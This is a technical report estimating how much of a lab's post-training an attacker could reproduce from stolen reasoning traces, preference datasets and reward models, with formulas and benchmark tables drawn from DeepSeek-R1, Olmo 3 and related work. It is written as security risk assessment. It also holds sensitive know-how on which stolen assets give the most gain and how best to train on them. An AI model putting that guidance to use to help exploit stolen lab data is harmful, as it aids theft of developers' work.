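# Stolen reward models, verifiers and preference data: how far they would let an attacker copy a lab's post-training

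## What post-training produces and what a thief would be trying to copy

Post-training is all the training an AI developer gives a language model after pretraining. Pretraining on trillions of words of web pages, papers and code produces a base model, which continues text fluently and holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. Post-training turns it into a product that follows instructions, reasons, uses tools and behaves as its developer intends. Along with the finished model, the developer ends up with worked solutions, records of which of two answers someone judged better, models that score answers, programs that check them, and simulated workplaces for the model to practise in. A thief who took only these assets and applied them to a weaker base model would reproduce some of the lab's post-training, and this report examines how much.

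No public experiment has tested an actual theft, so the available evidence comes from open research that trains models on the same kinds of asset and from labs' descriptions of their own pipelines. The security literature also has a gap. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out how a lab might protect its techniques and know-how, as a companion to earlier RAND work on protecting model weights. Its definition of an insight excludes both weights and raw datasets, and it does not estimate what a theft would be worth. A file of preference labels is neither a finished model nor a technique, so neither report covers it.

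### One run, from base model to final weights

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's InstructGPT to set a pattern for post-training that later labs have adapted. The fullest record of a more recent run comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. A user's request for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers can illustrate the steps.

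A lab first trains a base model. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and then went through two much shorter stages, which produced a file of learned numbers called the base weights. The team deliberately included some instruction data and reasoning traces in the later stages, so pretraining and post-training are not cleanly separated. If asked for the median function, a base model might write it, or it might continue with the next question of an imaginary exam.

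Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts paired with example answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. For the median task, an example might hold the request, a reasoning trace and the code. The trace is the written working, which here would note that a list of even length has two middle values for the function to average. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and its fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million examples, with traces written by other AI models. For much of the code, an open model called QwQ-32B attempted each problem up to 16 times, and the team kept the attempts that passed automatically generated tests. This step produces a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights partway through training. The dataset also stays on disk, as plain text that works with anyone's training software.

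Next the lab collects preferences by asking a person or another model which of two or more answers to the same prompt is best. Suppose the first answer to the median question sorts a copy of the list and returns the middle element, which is wrong whenever the list has an even number of entries. The second correctly averages the two middle values of an even-length list, but it sorts the user's list in place and so loses the original order. A labeller prefers the second. The prompt, both answers and the labeller's choice form one row in a preference dataset. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, mostly of answers from their own fine-tuned models. Answers written by the model being trained are on-policy data for that model. If a thief uses the same rows to train a different model, they are off-policy, because the labels judge answers that the thief's model did not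 write and might never write.

The lab can train a reward model on that dataset. The model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. After training on the median pair and thousands like it, it should score the second answer higher than the first, and it will also score a third answer that no labeller saw. The reward model is another file of weights, which the lab runs as a service during the next stage.

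Some labs do without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. The Olmo 3 team used DPO with 200,000 pairs, none of them judged by humans. They took each preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's open Qwen 3 family and each rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, on the theory that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

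Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no example answers. The model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT used a reward model as the scorer, on about 31,000 prompts. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts and a different scorer for each kind of task. For code, the scorer is a verifier that runs unit tests. A test for a median function might require that the list 1, 2, 3, 4 give 2.5, so an answer that returns 3 would fail.

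Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and three pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Olmo's method subtracts the average reward, 0.375, from each attempt's reward, so a passing answer gets +0.625 and a failing one gets −0.375. Training then makes passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

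The unit test does not cover the second answer's other fault, the reordered list, but a rubric can. It might list three criteria: the function is correct for odd and even lengths, it leaves the input unchanged, and it gives a clear error on an empty list. A grading model, which is a language model prompted or trained to score answers, checks the code against these criteria and awards perhaps two out of three. Ettinger and colleagues used a Qwen 3 model to grade answers to chat prompts, which no program can check, and had it return a score between 0 and 1.

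Models that act over many steps also need a task environment. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, defines a training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. The median function would now sit inside a working code repository that contains a bug. Some tests fail before the repair and must pass afterwards ("fail-to-pass"). Others, such as the odd-length case, already pass and must keep passing ("pass-to-pass"), so that the model cannot fix one thing by breaking another.

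Reinforcement learning leaves behind a wider variety of artifacts than any other step: prompts, test suites, rubrics, grading instructions, packaged copies of whole software environments, and the services that run them. Olmo's unit tests ran on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that executes short programs on demand. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's platform keeps a persistent log of every command issued in each simulated computer, along with its result. Outside vendors hold some assets of this kind. Reinforcement learning also produces the final weights, which anyone who has them can run immediately.

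The Olmo 3 run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, including about nine days of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues say the timing mostly reflects applying a recipe they had already settled on. The nine days therefore understate what the assets are worth, because a thief would hope to skip the work of finding that recipe and building its data.

### Not every lab has every asset

A target lab may not have the full set of post-training artifacts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning because a verifier supplies the reward. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the lab has dropped reward models that return a single learned score. For tasks that are hard to check, it writes rubrics, and the model being trained does the grading. Reinforcement learning improves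 the model's grading and answering together. A thief who wanted that grader would have to steal the model, since only the rubrics and prompts exist separately from it.

DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models, for areas such as mathematics and coding, by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then merges more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes answers and is trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. The specialists' weights sit in central storage during distillation. Each specialist is a working model, so stealing one is much closer to stealing the final weights than to stealing a dataset.

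The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production pipelines rarely consist of a single pass, and that labs keep updating their preference data and reward models. A thief would therefore copy a snapshot, partly fitted to a model the lab may already have replaced.

There is still good reason to think the assets account for much of the value. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek kept to a standard training method and put its effort into synthetic tasks and environments, which it credits with "essentially all of the observed gains". This is the developer's own attribution, and a weaker base model than DeepSeek's might gain less from the same material.

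### The share of the gap recovered

The question can now be put exactly. An attacker has a base model weaker than the lab's and one or more stolen assets, but not the final weights. Let A0 be the attacker's score on some test without the stolen asset, A1 its score with it, and L the score of the lab's final model. Then

share of the gap recovered = (A1 − A0) / (L − A0).

A share of 0 means the theft added nothing, and a share of 1 means the attacker caught up with the lab. The ratio is adapted from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as the student's gain over its weak supervisor, divided by the gap between that supervisor and the same strong model trained on correct labels. Only the arithmetic carries over, because in the theft case the weaker model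 is the one that learns.

In earlier work, the share of the gap recovered varied by task. Burns and colleagues found that strong students often recovered much of the gap on standard language benchmarks, but usually only about 10% when the task was to train a reward model. The share can also exceed 100%. In one mathematics experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor scored 11.4%, the supposed ceiling was 19.6%, and the best student reached 21.8%, a share of 127%. The share can also fall below zero if the asset makes the attacker's model worse.

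Most of the possible error comes from A0. Suppose, using invented scores, that the lab's model gets 80, the attacker's raw base model gets 20, and the attacker reaches 68 with the stolen asset. Measured from the raw base model, the theft recovered 48 of 60 points, or 80%. But if the attacker could have reached 65 with public data and tools, the theft added only 3 of the remaining 15 points, or 20%. Only the second figure measures the harm done by the theft, because the attacker could have gained the first 45 points without it.

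Public material of this kind is easy to find. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published post-training recipe, uses a downloadable reward model and considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. Olmo 3's post-training data is also all public. So A0 has to be the best the attacker could do lawfully with the same base model and computing budget. The budget matters because more training can raise scores on its own. When the Olmo team ran its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on the same data, the score on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, rose from 72.5 to 78.1. If the thief got those extra days in an experiment and the lawful rival didn't, the gain from longer training would be mistaken for a gain from the theft.

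A1 similarly depends on the attacker's skill. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Olmo model on the preferred answers from their preference pairs, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO to train on the same answers, each paired with its rejected alternative, raised the average to 72.9. A thief who used the data in the obvious way, by fine-tuning, would therefore have made the model worse. When judging risk, it makes sense to set A1 to the score from the best method the attacker could plausibly find.

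The choice of test also matters, and the published Olmo 3 scores allow a worked example. The 32-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning stands in for the attacker's starting point, the 200,000 preference pairs for the stolen asset, and Olmo 3.1, the model after extended reinforcement learning, for the lab's model. The example involves no actual theft, and the models compared all share one base model, whereas a real thief's model would have a different base from the lab's.

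| Benchmark | A0: after fine-tuning | A1: after preference pairs | L: Olmo 3.1 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 81% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 38% |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | 3% |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 | −8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | undefined |

The share of the gap that the same preference pairs close in the same model ranges from most of it to less than zero, depending on the benchmark. The share is meaningless on the chat benchmark, because later training erased everything the pairs had added and the lab's final model scores no higher than the starting point. It would also be mostly noise on MATH, another mathematics benchmark, where the starting and final models differ by only 0.6 points and repeated runs typically vary by about 0.25.

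Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. But those figures compare whole models, which reflect everything their developers did, while a single stolen asset may improve only one ability. Even among whole models, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds, besides one large general factor, a smaller and only borderline significant one that contrasts skill at agentic tasks with skill at vision and mathematics. A claim about what a thief would recover therefore has to name both the asset and the ability. It also has to account for which abilities the thief wants, since a thief may care a great deal about coding and not at all about safety.

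## Reasoning traces: training a weaker model on a stolen set of worked solutions

A set of reasoning traces is probably the easiest post-training asset for a thief to use. The thief needs only a base model, ordinary fine-tuning software and some rented GPUs. The public evidence is also unusually direct, because DeepSeek did something similar when it trained other companies' smaller models on traces from its own strongest model.

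### How a file of traces trains a model

Each row of the file holds a prompt, a trace and a final answer. At every position in the row, the training software compares the model's prediction for the next token with the token that actually comes next. The quantity it tries to reduce is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, the y's are the T tokens of the trace and answer, and p is the probability the thief's model gives to each of them. *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a common arrangement, in which the loss counts the reasoning and the answer but skips the user's prompt.

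Suppose the trace for the median function has reached the words "a list of even length has" and the next token is "two". If the thief's model gives "two" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to make "two" more likely, and the tokens the model predicted worst affect the adjustment most.

This procedure trains the model to reproduce the trace, so it never checks whether the answer is right. The lab has already done that. To build its dataset for the R1 model, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning, and kept only the correct ones. It checked answers with fixed rules where it could, and otherwise had another DeepSeek model compare them with a reference solution. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.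 A thief who has only the finished file can therefore still benefit from the lab's reinforcement learning and its verifiers.

A model also learns more from each trace than from each score. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, points out that reinforcement learning provides a fixed amount of information per attempt, regardless of its length. A failing grade on a 5,000-token solution doesn't identify the step that went wrong, whereas fine-tuning on a correct solution of that length gives the model 5,000 tokens to learn to predict.

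The filtering matters less than one might expect. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a public dataset of traces. In one set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on mathematics traces and its scores were averaged over eight benchmarks. Randomly selected traces gave 41.6, and traces verified by a GPT model gave 40.0. On an earlier dataset, verification raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average from 62.1 to 64.5 but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 45.0 to 41.9. A lab that guards its cleaned training set but not its raw logs of sampled answers has probably protected less than it thinks.

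### DeepSeek's experiment

The dataset in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has 804,745 rows with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Roughly 395,000 rows are mathematics and 211,000 are code. Another 178,000 cover general requests such as writing and factual questions, and the small remainder is science and logic. DeepSeek reports that training R1 from its existing base model took 147,000 GPU-hours, of which creating the fine-tuning data took only 5,000. Most of the rest went to the reinforcement learning that made the traces useful.

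DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this data, for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained a separate copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, code and science problems. That run lasted more than 10,000 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or over five million attempts in total. The copy fine-tuned on the traces did better on every benchmark DeepSeek reported for both.

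To estimate the share of the gap recovered, the copy trained by reinforcement learning can stand in for A0, the copy trained on traces for A1, and R1, which has 671 billion parameters, for L. On AIME 2024 they scored 47.0, 72.6 and 79.8 respectively, so the share is (72.6 − 47.0) / (79.8 − 47.0), or about 78%.

| Benchmark | A0: reinforcement learning only | A1: R1's traces | L: R1 | Share recovered |
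|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |

Among the other students, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, against 9.3 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which does not write long traces. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 55.5 and 69.7. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

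In one respect these results understate what a thief could do, because DeepSeek stopped after fine-tuning, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning would help substantially. In other respects the 78% overstates it. That figure is the highest of the four shares, and all four come from tests of mathematics, code or science with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* compares the same 32-billion-parameter student with other companies' models on a broader range of tasks. The student scored 56% on a mock version of AIME, where Anthropic's model of October 2024 scored 8%, but it scored 20% on BALROG, a benchmark of games, where Anthropic's model scored 33%.

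The bigger problem is A0, because a model from one particular reinforcement learning run is a weak stand-in for the best that an attacker could have done lawfully. At the time this hardly mattered. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model of the same size, scored 50.0 on AIME 2024, and using that score as A0 only lowers the share to 76%. But by June 2025 Guha and colleagues had released 1.2 million traces and used them to train a model with only 7 billion parameters that scored 69.0, which as A0 lowers the share to 33%. That figure is rough, since it mixes two model sizes and two teams' testing set-ups, but a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same public data would probably have scored higher and lowered the share further.

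The comparison is fairer at 7 billion parameters. Guha and colleagues measured 51.3 on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek's own student of that size and 69.0 for theirs, although the two started from different versions of Qwen. A thief who had stolen R1's dataset in mid-2025 to train a 7-billion-parameter model would have ended up with a weaker one than someone using free data. The free data existed because QwQ-32B, the open model that generated it, was itself a strong reasoner. Stolen traces can therefore lose most of their value once open models come close to the victim's.

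### How few traces are enough

A thief might not get all 800,000 rows, but *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 1,000. The researchers collected 59,029 questions, had a Google Gemini model write a trace for each, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0. They then changed how the model ran. When it was about to stop reasoning, the software instead inserted the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. This raised the score to 56.7, close to the Gemini model's 60.0.

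AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so these scores correspond to 8, 15, 17 and 18 correct answers. The jump from 8 to 15 is large enough to take seriously, but the student finished only one question behind its teacher. Qwen's developers had already trained the starting model to follow instructions. The model trained on 1,000 traces also scored lower than a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek's 800,000, which reached 72.6, although R1 was also a stronger teacher than Gemini.

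When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 traces at random, or only by length or only by variety, the AIME 2024 score was about 30% worse on average than with their careful selection. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 added little over the carefully chosen 1,000, so the small file could be nearly as useful to a thief as the pool. A thief who stole the pool could also repeat the selection, because the team made it with models that anyone can use. Correctness again seemed to matter little, since a grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct.

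Guha and colleagues group *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025) with *s1* as an effort to hand-pick around 1,000 hard, high-quality problems. Their own experiments instead measure how much additional data improves performance. The following scores come from several of these experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The starting scores differ by up to about three points between experiments, so small differences mean little.

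| Traces used | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Training on 12,000 traces, 1% of the full set, produced about 70% of the eventual gain on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, 35% of the gain on AIME 2024 and only 16% of the gain on coding. A small leak can therefore provide most of the gain on some tests, but the thief needs most of the file for competition mathematics and especially for code.

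Training did not improve the model's score on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions. It scored 12.7 before training and 10.2 after 1.2 million traces. This fits the usual explanation for why small sets work, which is that the base model has already learned a good deal of mathematics during pretraining, and the traces mainly teach it to use that knowledge by working at length and checking itself. A few thousand traces don't supply knowledge the model lacks.

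The traces don't have to match the thief's base model. When Guha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 traces, its AIME 2024 score rose from 4.7 to 37.0. The most capable lab is not always the best one to steal from. Traces from QwQ-32B produced better students than traces from R1, by 2.6 points on average in the mathematics experiment, even though R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 23 points on one of the science benchmarks. The team also had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rewrite the answers to the 1,000 *s1* questions. A student trained on those answers scored 40.0 on AIME 2024, against 56.7 for one trained on R1's answers to the same questions. Small models in particular can struggle to learn from very strong models' traces.

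### Mistakes that the file does not contain

When a student is trained on a fixed set of traces, it always predicts the next token of a solution that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher would never make, none of the traces cover the situation it is in, and another error becomes more likely. Adding more traces only partly fixes this. Thinking Machines Lab compares the problem to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a beginner rarely reaches.

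The traces contain some mistakes. R1 often tries an approach, notices that it fails and starts again, and a student model can learn to do the same. But the mistakes in the traces are R1's, and a smaller model makes different ones.

This does more harm on longer tasks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of making an unrecoverable error at each step. It would complete a 20-step task 82% of the time, but a 300-step task only 5% of the time. Real models recover from some errors, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows why good results on short problems may not carry over to long ones.

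Tool use adds another difficulty. In the earlier example of the bug in a code repository, a stolen trace might show the teacher opening the right file, changing two lines and running the tests, along with the output of each command. If the student instead edits a different file and breaks a test that used to pass, the dataset has no row with the repository in that state, and the thief can't find out what the next command would return without a working copy of the environment.

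DeepSeek's results provide little evidence about such tasks. Nearly all its rows are single exchanges, averaging between 1.0 and 1.1 rounds, and it reported only mathematics, science and programming-contest scores for the students. R1 also had only modest skill to pass on in this area. It solved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's earlier non-reasoning model. DeepSeek said it had not yet applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because the tasks take so long to evaluate. The student's weak result on BALROG's games is also a warning, but only a mild one because nobody had trained it on games.

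More recent work supports the same conclusion. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a commentary on research into how such training fails, observes that on long tasks students quickly reach states that are rare or absent in fixed teacher data. The 78% from competition mathematics therefore needs to be discounted before it is applied to an agent that works for hours, though this evidence doesn't establish by how much.

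### The repair needs the teacher

On-policy distillation, with which DeepSeek merges its specialist models, is a direct remedy, because the teacher scores every token of the student's own attempt. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab used, the score for a token is

log p(token, according to the teacher) − log p(token, according to the student),

with both models reading the same text up to that point. Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.6. If the teacher would have given it 0.5, the score is −0.18, a slight penalty. If the teacher would have given it 0.01, the score is −4.1, and training makes the student much less likely to write that token there again. In the chess comparison, the grandmaster now comments on each of the beginner's own moves.

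Thinking Machines Lab compared fine-tuning on reasoning traces with on-policy distillation, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Fine-tuning on 400,000 of the OpenThoughts prompts and responses brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 examples, each further gain required multiplying the amount of data, and the team estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million examples. On-policy distillation from a teacher in the same model family reached 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Even excluding the compute needed to generate the traces, which a thief would not have to spend, distillation used about one-ninth of the compute estimated for further fine-tuning.

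A thief who has only the traces cannot use this method. It needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student has just written, which a file of finished solutions doesn't contain. The thief would need the teacher's weights or a service that returns its probabilities for any text. An open model could serve as a substitute teacher, but *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method succeeds only if teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher offers abilities beyond what the student has already met in training. A student that has learned from a leading lab's traces may have little left to learn from a weaker open model.

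Reinforcement learning is the other way to train the student on its own attempts. It needs a verifier instead of a teacher, but it takes far more compute than on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of Qwen 3 for an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after learning from fixed traces. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Stolen traces and verifiers together are therefore more useful than traces alone, but less useful than the final weights, which would allow on-policy distillation.

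Long tasks, where fixed traces are weakest, can remain a problem even if the attacker has the teacher model. *On Policy Distillation* describes the teacher's token-by-token score as surprisingly brittle on these tasks.

### Raw traces and the summaries that users see

Labs often show users a short summary of a model's reasoning and keep the raw trace private. The summary and the trace are very different as training data, even when they describe the same solution.

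A reasoning model works out much of its answer in writing. Guha and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model scored 45.3 on AIME 2025 with its reasoning switched on and 2.0 with it off, using the same weights. A student needs to learn to produce that long working, including the false starts. In a raw trace for the median function, the model might propose returning the middle element, try it on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, see that the result is wrong and correct the method. A summary would contain only the correct method, which is to average the two middle values when the length is even. Fine-tuning on the summary trains the student to write down the right method immediately, which it often can't do on a hard problem.

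For some of its early training data, DeepSeek had a model turn each reasoning trace into a clean solution, with instructions to show the key steps, be concise and add no new reasoning. The result is a good explanation for a reader, but it leaves out how the model found the steps. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly notes that solutions written by people often omit reflection and verification.

An experiment by Guha and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the loss. They took 12,000 traces averaging about 11,600 tokens and used cues such as "wait" to remove the passages in which the model reconsidered its work, which cut the average to 328 tokens. The model they trained scored 15.0 on AIME 2024 before training on any traces, 34.0 after training on the full traces, and 5.0 after training on the shortened ones. The shortened traces also lowered its scores on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. They helped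 only on GPQA Diamond, and by much less than the full traces did.

This cut was crude, and what remained was probably worse than a summary that a lab would write for its users, which might teach considerably more if it were good. But the team also tried keeping only traces that were originally at most 2,048 tokens long, without editing them. The average over its benchmarks still fell by a third, from 51.4 to 34.2. Some of that drop comes from having fewer examples, but the results suggest that much of the traces' value comes from long, unedited working on hard problems.

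Hiding the raw traces therefore protects a lab against people who collect its model's outputs through an API, but not against someone who copies the stored training data, which has to include the full traces in readable form for the lab's own fine-tuning.

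## Preference datasets and the reward models trained on them

A file of traces covers only the solutions that the lab's model wrote. Preference data can help a thief more, because a reward model trained on it will score any answer, including flawed ones from the thief's own model. But the lab's comparisons describe the lab's answers, and a reward model that works well for one language model can work poorly for another. The dataset is probably more useful for training a different model, while the finished reward model is more dependable for choosing among answers the thief's model has already written.

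### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Labs commonly train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

For each row of the preference dataset, training then reduces

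loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

Suppose an untrained reward model scores the preferred answer to the median question 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is −0.3, so the model assigns the labeller's choice a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.85. If training moves the scores to 1.3 and −0.7, the difference becomes 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.3 means nothing by itself, and a thief can't safely compare scores across prompts.

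A reward model's quality depends on both the comparisons and the language model it starts from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models and tested them on a benchmark that mostly involves picking the one correct answer out of four. With the same comparisons, a reward model built on the raw 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 64.9, one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 72.8, and one built on the 70-billion-parameter version scored 76.1. A thief who has the comparisons but only a weak model to start from will train a weaker reward model than the lab did.

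A stolen reward model keeps the strength of the lab's starting model, and it may be useful for more than scoring outputs. Labs often build a reward model from their own fine-tuned language model, in which case the file contains an altered copy of most of that model's weights. It is not known how much of the language model's ability to generate text a thief could restore.

### The reward inside a tuned model

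A thief with the dataset can skip the reward model and use DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their derivation starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible model under this objective is

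π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. That leaves a loss that involves no separate reward model:

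loss = −log σ(β log(π/π_ref) for the preferred answer − β log(π/π_ref) for the rejected answer).

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected answer a fifth as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30 and 0.1 × log 0.2 = −0.16. The difference of 0.46 gives a predicted 61% chance that the labeller would choose the preferred answer, so further training will widen the gap between the two rewards.

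A model's tuned weights and its reference model therefore together contain a reward. Anyone who has both can compute it by running an answer through each and subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the tuned model's. If an attacker steals a lab's final weights and an earlier checkpoint, they also get a version of its reward model, even if the lab kept the reward model itself secure. The formula recovers the lab's reward exactly only if training reached the optimum, which real training does not. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies the same subtraction to two unrelated models, Llama and Gemma, and notes that very rare tokens can distort the raw difference.

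In some settings, the implicit reward also ranks responses less reliably than an ordinary reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six small models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind ranked correctly; guessing would score 50%.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
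|---|---|---|
| Chat answers like the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The weakness arises because the implicit reward depends on exact wording. In a simpler test, the researchers trained models to prefer a few handwritten sentences expressing agreement over others expressing disagreement. The ordinary reward models ranked every pair correctly when those sentences were paraphrased, while the implicit rewards ranked about 2% of them correctly. Raising the probability of one phrasing can lower the probability of another with the same meaning.

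An implicit reward can recognise answers that its language model cannot write. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked out the valid route in 99% of test pairs, although the model could not produce a valid route.

Even one set of weights may contain a usable reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an "endogenous reward" that researchers derived from a single model's next-token scores. The derivation assumes the model learned from nearly optimal examples. On several instruction-following benchmarks, training with this reward beat plain fine-tuning.

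### Labels for another model's answers

The lab's comparisons are off-policy data for the thief's model, so they may miss its most common mistakes. For example, the two median programs both ran and had only subtle faults, so comparing them would do little to help a weaker model whose programs often crash.

DPO has another difficulty with such data. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images as well as text, argues that DPO's updates fade on preferred answers that the model would almost never write. Suppose the thief's model gives a short preferred answer a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and training raises this to 10⁻³⁰. With β at 0.1, the answer's implicit reward rises by 2.3. Even if the rejected answer's probability doesn't change, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. Further updates are then small, although the model still almost never writes the preferred answer.

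When preference data came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference model. This makes the preferred answers more likely before DPO begins. The risk is that this fine-tuning makes the model worse, as with Olmo earlier, whose average score fell after fine-tuning on preferred answers. The risk is smaller for a thief with a weak base model, since the lab's preferred answers are probably better than anything the model now writes.

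Off-policy preferences have nonetheless worked well in practice. One example is the Allen Institute's Tülu 3, a 2024 recipe for post-training Llama models. Its preference data covered 271,000 prompts, with answers from many models, including some from the model being trained. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers for about $10,000. According to Malik and colleagues, DPO on this data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over nine tests from 54.1 to 60.3.

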